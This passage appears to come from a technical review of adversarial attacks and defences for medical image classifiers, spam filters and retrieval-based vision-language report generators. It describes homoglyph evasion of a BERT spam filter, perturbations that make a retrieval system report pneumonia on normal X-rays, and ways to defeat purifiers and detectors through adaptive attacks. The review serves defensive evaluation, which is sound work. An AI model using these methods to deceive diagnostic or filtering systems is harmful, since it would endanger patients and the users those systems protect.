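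The small gap within the family is less impressive than it looks, because the filter already detected between 94.1% and 97.2% of spam altered by the five similar attacks before any adversarial training, which left little room to improve. There was far more room to improve on homoglyph attacks, where the original filter detected only 41.3% of altered spam. Training on the two other attacks gave about two-thirds of the improvement that full training did, so transfer between families was substantial but incomplete.

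The evidence across families also comes mostly from homoglyphs. The other attack in that group, which reorders text with hidden control characters, left a gap of only 4.0 points. Salman and colleagues found that this attack does not survive delivery by SMS.

They then combined the partly trained filter with two different models and flagged a message even when only one of the three classified it as spam. Detection under homoglyph attack rose from 79.7% to 88.6%. The combined system wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.3% for the original BERT filter. Enlarging a similar ensemble to seven models raised the false-alarm rate to 11.4%.

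### From photographs and text messages to scans

None of these benchmarks includes medical scans, so applying their results to medicine is an inference. The safest inference is that a defense that works against one kind of attack may not work against another, because a warp or patch can take an X-ray, like a photograph, outside the set used in training.

The percentages do not carry over to medical images. On balanced data, random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy across ImageNet's 1,000 classes but 50% for a pneumothorax classifier with two. The budgets may not fit either, because Ma and colleagues defeated a chest X-ray classifier with much smaller changes than most tests on photographs allow. The ranking of defences could also change, since it depends on the attacks chosen. Warping, compression and texture have plausible counterparts in scans, but snow does not, and greyscale X-rays have no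 colours to change.

Perceptual training can teach a model to ignore signs of disease. The LPIPS distance relies on a network trained on everyday pictures and on online workers' judgements of whether two such pictures looked the same. Removing a faint line at the edge of a lung may barely affect this distance, yet that line can be the only sign of a pneumothorax. If the perturbation set includes X-rays with the line removed, training will teach the model to give the same answer with or without it. Before using the method, a developer would need radiologists to check that the allowed changes do not alter the diagnosis, since some of Pal and colleagues' altered X-rays changed a clinician's reading.

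The spam results are more relevant to models that read clinical notes or billing text, where an attacker could also swap in look-alike letters. Hospital software might remove the attack by converting those letters to a standard form before the model reads them, or it might leave them unchanged. A test would have to send the altered text through the hospital's own systems, as Salman and colleagues did with real phones.

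## Defence experiments on medical models

Most defence experiments on medical models use test attacks that closely resemble the ones used to build the defence. The standard set includes FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the basic iterative method (BIM), MI-FGSM and DeepFool. BIM works like PGD but always starts from the unaltered image, and MI-FGSM is a version of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction.

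| Data | Defence | Attacks used to build or tune it | Test attacks | Main result | Any unseen attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of mammograms, 590 patients | Adversarial training | BIM | 14 attacks, including BIM | AUC 0.685 clean, 0.548 under the worst attack | New search methods only |
| 9,548 mammograms in two collections | Adversarial training with an extra loss term | PGD | PGD with a smaller budget | AUC 0.69 clean, 0.68 and 0.67 attacked | No |
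| Health records and chest X-rays | Explanation-based detector | Attacked examples, at least to set the cut-off | Edited records; PGD and Carlini-Wagner on X-rays | 77% detection accuracy on records, 88% on X-rays | Carlini-Wagner, in a transfer test |
| X-rays, retinal photographs, brain MRI | Noise-based detector | FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool | The same four | 94.8% detected, 3.0% false alarms | No |
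| Chest X-rays | Adversarial training | Apparently included text-guided changes | Text-guided changes, FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | AUC 0.80 clean and undefended, 0.54 attacked and defended | No |
| CT, tissue and cell images | Two defences for a vision-language model | None | FGSM, PGD, BIM, MI-FGSM | Accuracy sometimes lower than with no defence | Yes, but only standard searches |
| Chest X-rays | Four input defences for a retrieval system | None | A new attack on retrieval | 39% to 57% of attacks succeeded | Yes |

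### Adversarial training alone

Adversarial training appears to give medical models some protection against attacks absent from training. Its success on MedNIST, a benchmark of 58,954 images, depended heavily on the strength of the training attack and the share of attacked images in the training set. However, MedNIST is an easy test because the model only has to name the type of scan, such as a head CT or a hand X-ray, not find a disease.

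Classifiers of cancer images are harder to defend. Before any attack, three classifiers for lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI had accuracies of 75.4%, 76.4% and 93.6%. PGD lowered these by as much as 49.8, 52.9 and 87.3 percentage points. Training on batches of half clean and half PGD images restored up to 42.9, 35.7 and 73.2 points, but it helped less as the perturbations grew. The other two test attacks, FGSM and BIM, search the same kind of perturbation set as PGD and are usually weaker, so neither was a hard test of whether the defence transfers to unseen attacks.

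Results from the same classifiers also support combining adversarial testing with abstention. The clean images on which a tiny perturbation changed the model's answer were often ones it already got wrong. Leaving out the most sensitive fifth of images raised clean accuracy by 3.7 to 5.9 points. A hospital could send such images to a radiologist even if it never expected an attack.

Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding comparison in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*. Their classifier reads two mammograms of the same breast, taken about a year apart, and looks for changes. The data came from 293 women with cancer and 297 without, and every earlier mammogram was normal. The researchers retrained the classifier on a mix of clean and BIM-attacked images, then tested it against BIM and 13 other attacks, including a new one aimed at the comparison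 between the two mammograms. The attacker could alter only the later mammogram and had no access to the target classifier, so the researchers generated all the attacks using a separate model that reads a single mammogram.

| Attack | AUC without a defence | AUC after training on BIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.685 |
| FGSM | 0.405 | 0.584 |
| BIM | 0.322 | 0.573 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.376 | 0.572 |
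| PGD | 0.289 | 0.573 |
| AutoAttack | 0.308 | 0.585 |
| The new attack | 0.205 | 0.548 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the model tended to rank healthy women above women with cancer. Adversarial training prevented that reversal under every attack. It also protected about as well against most unfamiliar attacks as against BIM. The new attack lowered AUC by 0.025 more than BIM did, which is less than the variation between the five rounds of cross-validation.

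The protection therefore transferred well between search methods, but it was weak against all of them. The retrained model's AUC was 0.185 above chance on clean data and 0.048 above chance under the new attack, so only about a quarter of the margin remained. These figures may also overstate the protection, because the attacker never had access to the retrained model. When the substitute model had a different architecture from the target, the undefended classifier's AUC under the new attack was 0.418 instead of 0.205, and the retrained classifier's was 0.577 instead of 0.548.

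### Feature learning on 9,548 mammograms

Some of the same researchers tried to improve the training itself. In *Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues used 4,346 images from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh and 5,202 images from 1,775 patients in a public Chinese collection. They compared training on clean images, on PGD images and on an equal mixture of the two, each with and without a method they call adversarially robust feature learning (ARFL). They also tested TRADES, an established form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust performance.

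| Training | Pittsburgh, clean AUC | Pittsburgh, attacked | Chinese collection, clean AUC | Chinese collection, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| PGD images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Equal mixture | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Equal mixture with ARFL | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
| TRADES | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.619 |

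Training on PGD images alone did badly. On the Pittsburgh images, it gave a slightly lower AUC under attack than ordinary training, and on the Chinese images, it pushed clean AUC below chance. Hao and colleagues suggest the collections may be too small, since earlier work found that adversarial training can need very large datasets. Developers with only a few thousand scans therefore have good reason to keep clean images in the training data.

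The benefit of ARFL itself is less clear. On the Chinese images, the equal mixture accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and ARFL added 0.010, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 between rounds of cross-validation. On the Pittsburgh images, ARFL added 0.082, but the result for the mixture alone varied by 0.094 between rounds. Hao and colleagues' significance test compares ARFL on the mixture with ARFL on PGD images alone, so it does not measure how much ARFL adds to the mixture.

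ARFL is meant to reward features that correlate with the diagnosis. It adds this term to the training loss:

L_robust = −(1/HW) · Σ σ(|f_ij · y|)

Here f_ij is the value at position (i, j) of the network's last feature map, which has height H and width W. The sum runs over all positions, σ maps each value to between 0 and 1, and y is +1 for cancer and −1 otherwise. Because y is always +1 or −1, |f_ij · y| equals |f_ij|, so the formula doesn't depend on the diagnosis. As published, the term rewards strong features whether or not they support the correct diagnosis. It may still help, but probably for a different reason from the one given.

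The attack in these tests was also extremely small. Hao and colleagues trained with a PGD budget of 0.01 but tested with 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the test budget is about a fortieth of one step on the usual 256-step scale, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the perturbation. Even this attack reduced the undefended model's AUC from 0.649 to 0.415 on the Chinese images. The robustness results provide little evidence about attacks of normal size, and none about unseen attacks, because the study used PGD for both training and testing.

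### Wavelet denoising with adversarial training

Shamshiri, Liu and Sohn (2024), in *Adversarial robust image processing in medical digital twin*, studied a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a physical object that receives data from it. Theirs diagnoses breast cancer from thermograms (images of skin temperature). After finding that small perturbations could mislead the system, they combined adversarial training with a purifier that uses wavelet denoising. They report that this made the system substantially more resistant to attack. They also evaluated the system on a dataset of diabetic foot ulcers.

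Wavelet denoising separates an image into coarse shapes and fine detail, removes the weakest detail and rebuilds the image. The simplest version stores two neighbouring pixels with values of 100 and 104 as their average, 102, and the difference of each pixel from that average, 2. If the threshold is 3, the filter deletes the difference and both pixels become 102. Neighbours of 100 and 160 differ from their average by 30, so the filter keeps the edge between them.

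The filter uses no attacked images and suits attacks that add faint, fine-grained patterns. It should do much less against warping, which moves strong edges without weakening them. Warped images left out of training would therefore be a demanding test of the combination. The threshold also matters for diagnosis. A thermogram is mostly smooth areas of heat and can probably lose some fine detail safely, but the first sign of cancer on a mammogram may be a cluster of tiny, faint specks of calcium.

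### Detecting attacks from the model's explanations

Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, built a detector for health records as well as images. They reasoned that an attack changes which parts of the input the model relies on, even when the input looks normal. To measure this they used SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features. The value for feature i is

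φ_i = Σ_S w(S) · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is any set of the other features, v(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in S, and the weights w(S) average over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age and blood pressure. The average risk is 20%. Knowing only the blood pressure raises the prediction to 50%, knowing only the age raises it to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 70%. Blood pressure adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 35 points. Age adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full rise of 50 points. For a chest X-ray, each pixel has such a value, and the values form a map of what the model relied on. In one genuine X-ray, the important pixels formed clusters in the chest, while in the attacked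 versions they were scattered.

The experiments covered three tasks. A model trained on intensive-care records from Boston predicted deaths with 81% accuracy, and the same kind of model predicted high blood pressure with 73% accuracy from the records of 110,300 patients in the Henan-Renmin dataset. An attack that edits a few entries lowered these figures to 43% and 44%. The third model recognised an enlarged heart on chest X-rays with 82% accuracy. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0% because the researchers let the attack run until each image fooled the model. The detectors were 77% accurate on the records and 88% accurate on the X-rays, and Watson and Al Moubayed report that this is more than 10 points above earlier methods.

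Some versions of the detector learned from both genuine and attacked examples. Two others trained an autoencoder, the compress-and-rebuild network found in some one-class detectors, only on the SHAP values of genuine inputs. Watson and Al Moubayed say these versions can recognise new attacks without retraining, and they included Carlini-Wagner images to test transfer from PGD. However, a second classifier set the cut-off for a suspicious rebuilding error, and it learned from errors labelled as genuine or adversarial, so even these versions were not fully attack-agnostic. A developer could avoid this problem by setting the cut-off from genuine data alone.

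Medical records are a useful test case because few image defences apply to them. Blurring and adding slight Gaussian noise, for example, don't work on diagnosis codes. SHAP values can be computed for any kind of input, so a defence that uses them could extend to billing data, where Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues saw the clearest financial motive for an attack.

### Detecting attacks with added noise

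*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a much simpler, noise-based detector that needs no second network. It relies on adversarial perturbations being precise and fragile. The system classifies a scan, adds weak random noise, classifies it again and measures how much the prediction changes. The prediction should hardly change on a clean scan. On an attacked scan, the noise should disrupt the perturbation and let the prediction move back towards the correct class.

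The detector flags a scan if the prediction moves by more than

θ = 2 · std(t)

where t is the set of changes that the same noise causes on clean scans. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the threshold is 0.10. A clean scan whose pneumonia probability moves from 0.92 to 0.89 passes. An attacked scan that moves from 0.04 to 0.81 does not. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska repeated the noise eight times for each scan and took the median, so that one unlucky draw could not decide the result.

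The experiments used three networks on children's chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans, with accuracies on clean images between 89% and 99%. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and PGD with budgets of up to 0.01, and DeepFool. With a noise level of 0.03, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Detection ranged from 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs, to 99.8%, for DeepFool on brain scans. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught fewer attacks with every network and raised more false alarms.

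The main test excluded scans that the network had misclassified before any attack, as well as scans on which the attack had failed. The second group was large for some attacks. FGSM, for example, changed the network's answer on only 71% of images. For one network on chest X-rays, the researchers also report results with both groups included and a threshold chosen by hand. Detection was 86.1%, compared with an average of 99.1% for the same network in the main test, and false alarms were 3.0% instead of 2.5%.

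Leaving out failed attacks is defensible, because missing an attack that changed nothing does no harm. Leaving out misclassified scans is harder to justify, since a hospital doesn't know which scans its model has got wrong. The model also tends to be unsure about these scans, and noise changes an unsure prediction more easily. In the fuller test, the detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of the 429 clean scans on which the model's prediction was closest to the correct answer. On the other 195, the rate works out at about 5.4%. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska suggest discarding low-confidence cases to improve detection, but they selected those cases by comparing the prediction on the original scan with the correct diagnosis, and a hospital has neither.

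None of the four attacks was unseen, because the researchers tried five noise levels and kept the one that worked best overall against these attacks. The best level was 0.01 against DeepFool, which makes smaller changes than the other attacks, and ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 against the others. An attack with larger or differently shaped changes might need a level that the researchers did not try. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska accept that weak noise would not disrupt an added patch, though they expect a radiologist to notice one. They also describe the method as resistant to adaptive attacks but did not test any, and an attacker can search for a perturbation that still works despite random noise.

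### False alarms when attacks are rare

Like a one-class detector, the noise-based detector would raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share p of scans is attacked, the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of clean scans, then the chance that a flagged scan was attacked is

P(attacked, given flagged) = d · p / [d · p + f · (1 − p)]

If one scan in 10,000 were attacked, the noise-based detector would have a 94.8% chance of catching it and would wrongly flag about 300 of the others. A flagged scan would therefore have about a 0.3% chance of having been attacked.

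| Share of scans attacked | False alarms for each true alarm | Chance that a flagged scan was attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 316 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 24% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.3 | 78% |

A department that takes 500 scans a day would have 15 false alarms every day and one attack about every 20 days. Improving detection would hardly help, because even a detector that caught every attack would raise 300 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 3.0% to 0.3% would reduce that to about 32 false alarms for each true one. For half of all alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean scan in 10,500.

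The explanation-based detector would do worse at this attack rate. If its 88% accuracy on X-rays applied equally to genuine and attacked images, it would raise about 1,360 false alarms for each true one. With its 77% accuracy on health records, it would raise nearly 3,000.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a radiologist reads each flagged scan without the model's answer, manual reading increases by 3%, and some of that extra work goes to uncertain cases that deserve a second look anyway. If every alarm starts a security investigation, staff will probably soon ignore them. A radiologist also can't tell whether a scan was attacked just by looking at it, because the perturbation may be invisible, so confirming an attack would require a trusted copy of the original.

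The base rate also varies with the setting. If an insurer screens images from a clinic already under suspicion, one in ten might be altered, and most of the same detector's alarms would then be correct.

### Text-guided changes to chest X-rays

The text-guided attack of Pal and colleagues uses a diffusion model to rebuild the whole X-ray, whereas the attacks in the detector experiments slightly change individual pixels or edit a few entries in a record. Adversarial training protected the classifier better than smoothing or compression, and the benefit grew with the share of attacked images in training. With 50% attacked images, the multi-disease classifier's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.49, and with 75% it rose to 0.54, which is only slightly better than chance.

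The attack also produced different kinds of error. In one example, it changed the classifier's output from fluid around the lungs to emphysema, while FGSM and PGD changed it to no disease. In other examples, the classifier reported a disease on X-rays labelled normal. A defence tuned to catch only missed disease would not detect such false findings, which could send a healthy patient for further tests or support a false insurance claim.

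Pal and colleagues did not test a diffusion purifier. It might help less here than against PGD, because diffusion purifiers push an image towards those a diffusion model would typically generate, and these altered X-rays already come from a diffusion model. Researchers could measure how well a purifier and classifier together handle an unseen attack by training the classifier on pixel attacks alone, placing the purifier in front of it and testing the combination on generated X-rays.

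### Vision-language models

A vision-language model converts images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that it can compare directly. It can classify a scan by finding the written label whose embedding is closest to the scan's. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested such models after federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient data. They simulated five hospitals and used three collections of small images, showing organs on CT, bowel tissue and kidney cells.

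They then added two defences that require no training and no examples of attacks. Test-time counter-attack (TTC) treats an image as a likely attack if its embedding is unusually stable under random noise, and changes the image further to push the embedding away from its current position. CLIPure purifies the embedding instead of the image, using a diffusion model to move it towards embeddings typical of clean images. The table gives accuracy for the model trained with the most common federated method, under PGD with a budget of 0.01.

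| Images, accuracy (%) | No attack, no defence | PGD, no defence | PGD with TTC | PGD with CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT | 90.1 | 77.0 | 21.0 | 73.8 |
| Bowel tissue | 84.7 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 39.0 |
| Kidney cells | 59.0 | 3.7 | 32.1 | 3.7 |

Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences reduce the effects of the attacks, and that CLIPure does so more consistently. Their figures are less favourable. With TTC, accuracy on attacked CT images was 56 points lower than with no defence. CLIPure made little difference at this budget. It helped somewhat more at a budget of 0.05, where it raised accuracy on bowel tissue from 12.4% to 19.2%, but perturbations of that size are visible by the researchers' own similarity measure.

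TTC's apparent success on kidney cells is doubtful. Accuracy was exactly 32.07% under all four attacks at all three strengths, which is what one would expect if the model gave the same answer for every image. The attack success rate can also hide such damage. On the CT images under PGD, it was 13.6% with and without TTC, although accuracy had collapsed. Anyone testing a defence should therefore report accuracy with and without it, on both clean and attacked images.

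Fime and colleagues trained only the final classifier and kept the image encoder, which turns images into embeddings, frozen after general pretraining. Freezing the encoder is a common way to save effort and avoid forgetting, but it preserves any weakness of a publicly available encoder. An attacker could download the same encoder and use it to prepare perturbations. Shared ImageNet weights helped black-box attackers in a similar way in the experiments of Bortsova and colleagues.

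### Systems that retrieve medical reports

Some systems look up similar cases before answering. Given an X-ray, a retriever finds the closest matching reports in a database, and a vision-language model uses them to write a new report. An attacker who can alter the X-ray may therefore be able to change the answer by making the system retrieve the wrong reports.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, tested this on 100 chest X-rays the system had correctly described as normal. An attack succeeded if the system then reported that the patient had pneumonia. The attacker had no access to the target system's internals and prepared the images on other models. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 57% to 98% of the X-rays, depending on the retriever and the language model. Another language model, DeepSeek, judged the reports, and its judgements matched human annotators' on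 96.6% of a sample of 500.

The researchers then placed four existing defences in front of the system, one at a time. None of them uses examples of this attack, so the test fairly measures protection against an unseen attack. The two columns show results for LLaVA, a general vision-language model, and LLaVA-Med, a version adapted to medicine.

| Input defence | Attacks that succeeded, LLaVA-Med (%) | Attacks that succeeded, LLaVA (%) |
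|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52 | 51 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 55 | 51 |
| ComDefend, a compression network | 57 | 44 |
| DiffPure | 43 | 39 |

DiffPure was the best defence for both models, but the new attack still succeeded on about 40% of X-rays. Two older attacks succeeded against DiffPure on 14% to 19% of X-rays, so testing with those alone would have overstated its protection against the new one. With 100 X-rays, each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, so the differences between the other three defences are too small to rank them. The new attack was not designed to evade any of the four defences, and a version that was might succeed more often.

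The choice of retriever had a larger effect than any of these defences. With a budget of 2/255 and LLaVA-Med, the attack succeeded on 98% of X-rays when the system used the PMC-CLIP retriever, 48% with BiomedCLIP and 14% with MONET. MONET's advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at 32/255 the attack succeeded on 87% of X-rays with MONET. Shang and colleagues tested each retriever separately, so they did not test whether a system could catch the attack by running two retrievers and passing the case to a radiologist when they return conflicting reports.

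## Tests by attackers who know the defence

Most of the experiments on medical models used attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the defence around it. An attacker who knows about a purifier or detector can look for changes to the input that defeat it as well. Researchers who test published defences with such adaptive attacks often find much lower robust accuracy than the original studies reported.

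### How a defence can hide the gradient

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss. A defence can make this gradient useless without removing the harmful changes. Suppose a system rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier reads it. Pixel values of 100 and 100.1 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show PGD how to change the pixel. But an attacker who raises the pixel from 100 to 105 makes it round to 112, so a change of 5 to the pixel changes the classifier's input by 16.

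Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Rounding and similar operations have no useful gradient, randomness changes the gradient on every run, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. Diffusion purifiers combine randomness with a long chain, which makes them especially hard to test. Attackers can often work around these obstacles, for example by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when they compute the gradient.

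### Attacking the complete system

A fair test attacks the classifier, purifier and detector together. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that achieves

max over x′ in N(x) of E_r [ L(f(g_r(x′)), y) − λ · s(g_r(x′)) ]

Here N(x) is the perturbation set, g_r is the purifier with random numbers r, f is the classifier, L is its loss for the correct label y, and s is the detector's suspicion score. E_r averages over the purifier's randomness, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) uses an objective of this kind without the detector term, and *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) uses one that includes a detector.

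A test can use such a formula and still be weak. Suppose λ is 1, the detector flags any suspicion score above 1, and two images both fool the classifier. The first has a loss of 6 and a suspicion score of 4, for a total of 2. The second has a loss of 1.5 and a score of 0, for a total of 1.5. The search picks the first because its total is higher, but only the second gets past the detector. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that many published tests maximised a quantity that was a poor guide to whether the attack succeeded.

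Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is not working properly.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats one with many steps | The longer search should do at least as well |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has more information |
| Random changes fool the model where gradient attacks fail | Harmful changes exist, but the gradient does not lead to them |
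| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one |
| An unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified | The attacker could replace the whole image |

*MedRDF* showed a related sign when its accuracy rose under attack. *Keep It Real* reports the same problem in its own tests. Its first attack on a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69%, above the base accuracy, and the paper concludes that the attack had not produced usable gradients. A different attack on a weaker purifier, with nine diffusion steps, lowered accuracy to an average of 28.1%.

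A test can be unsound even if it shows none of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs.

### Re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat models that the original researchers had chosen. One randomised defence dropped from 32.8% accuracy to 0% under a stronger attack that its developers had dismissed as "computationally impossible". The accuracy of PixelDefend, an early purifier, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%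 on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training was one of the two approaches that kept their claimed accuracy, but adding another defence to it did not always help. A method that recodes each pixel as a row of zeros and ones was reported to reach 80% accuracy when combined with adversarial training. The new attack reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the combined model on a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

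By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen of them and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single attack would have defeated all thirteen. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

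### Five defences for medical images

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) ran adaptive tests on five medical defences in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. A health-care cybersecurity workshop published the study in 2024 as *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*.

The MGM defence is a one-class detector fitted to the classifier's last hidden layer. GMM combines adversarial training with a similar detector fitted separately to each diagnosis. The ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained partly on attacked images. The denoiser is a network built into the classifier to remove noise. RBF adds layers of radial basis functions, which respond most strongly to inputs near learned reference points.

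Levy and colleagues first repeated the attack originally used to test each defence, then ran their own with the same L∞ budget. The last two rows of the table give Dice scores for outlining a lesion, multiplied by 100, and the other rows give accuracy in percent. The GMM figures cover the classifier and detector together.

| Defence and images | No attack | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
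|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-rays | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble, lung nodules on CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser, chest X-rays | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF, chest X-rays | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM, chest X-rays | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM, retinal scans | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| RBF, brain MRI (Dice) | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF, skin lesions (Dice) | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

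Classification accuracy was about 50 points lower on average when the attacker knew the defence. MGM and the ensemble had performed almost as well under the original attack as on clean images, so those results did not indicate how badly they would do once the attacker knew the defence. On skin lesions, RBF scored higher under the original attack than the baseline did on clean images, which suggests that the attack was weak.

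Of the five, GMM is the closest to the combination of known-attack training and attack-agnostic detection. Adversarial training made it harder to defeat than MGM, and Levy and colleagues had to attack it in two stages. Even so, GMM gave the right outcome on fewer than one in five attacked images.

The RBF results on chest X-rays are the least reliable. Levy and colleagues could not obtain the original code, so they put the RBF layers into a different network, where the defence lowered accuracy even under the original attack. They also replaced the ensemble's network and its private CT data, but these substitutions matter less because the ensemble reproduced its strong result against the original attack before falling to 0%.

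### Medical Aegis

Yao and two colleagues report the opposite result for Medical Aegis, a two-part defence that they describe as the first to withstand strong adaptive attacks on medical images. All three had earlier helped design the camouflage attack in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint*, so they knew how such detectors fail.

Yao and colleagues began by measuring how much an attacker could change a network's internal features on retinal photographs. With an L∞ budget of 4/256, an attack could raise the average activity of the second-to-last layer by 481%, but the average activity of an early layer by only 7%. Light JPEG compression reduced these figures to 199% and 0.3%. Medical Aegis therefore compresses each image and then checks it with a detector that uses features from both early and late layers. They trained the detector against an attacker trying to evade it.

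The tests used 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays, with two networks for each. The strongest adaptive attacks had full access to the classifier and detector, a budget of 16/256 and an approximate gradient through the compression. The detector separated attacked from clean images with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.93 alone, and between 0.987 and 1.00 with compression. Under the camouflage attack, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of at most 0.05 on retinal photographs, meaning it rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

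An ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack was more successful than any of these adaptive attacks. On retinal photographs it lowered the AUC of Medical Aegis to 0.923 with one network and 0.936 with the other. Without compression, the detector had scored 0.977 and 0.970 against the same attack, so compression weakened the defence in this case. Yao and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can still choose an older attack, so the worst-case AUC for the first network is no higher than 0.923. When an adaptive attack does worse than a standard one, it probably does not target the system's weakest point.

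The two medical studies don't contradict each other, because Levy and colleagues did not test Medical Aegis. Its results are better evidence than a test with standard attacks alone, but they come from the people who built it. The adaptive attacks ran for 100 steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. The attacks also stayed within L∞ and L2 budgets, so the results provide little evidence about warps or generated textures.

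### Revised figures for diffusion purifiers

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with an adaptive attack. They estimated the gradient through the whole purifier with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared this method with a more direct calculation, using PGD and averaging over the purifier's randomness in both cases. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the direct one.

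The choice of attack also mattered. With the direct gradient, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, almost 17 points higher than PGD did. Many purifier results, including most of those for AToP, rely on AutoAttack and may therefore be too high. A common shortcut for attacking purifiers, which assumes that the purifier leaves the image roughly unchanged, was weaker still, leaving DiffPure at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that the assumption is reasonable for JPEG compression or blurring but not for a diffusion purifier, which noticeably changes even clean images.

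Kassis and colleagues then found further errors in the gradient code of earlier tests. They also objected that most of those tests judged success from a single purification of the final attacked image, although DiffPure purifies an image differently each time. Suppose an attacked image fools the system on 10% of purifications. It will usually be counted as safe in a single trial, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had also warned that a single trial underestimates the risk from resubmitted images.

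The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure and GDMP, a related purifier that uses the input image to guide each denoising step. The first three tests and the majority vote used an L∞ budget of 8/255. The studies used different classifiers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Test, accuracy (%) | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier adaptive tests | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| Lee and Kim, direct or closely approximated gradient | 46.8 | 24.1 |
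| Kassis and colleagues, all of ten purifications must be right | 17.2 | 7.0 |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten purifications | 39.5 | 16.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack, majority vote of 128 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The relevant row depends on how the system will be used. An insurer that lets a clinic resubmit rejected images should look at the row in which all ten purifications must be right. The risk is lower for a hospital model that reads each X-ray once. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients but kept the single trial, DiffPure had 48.05% accuracy, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

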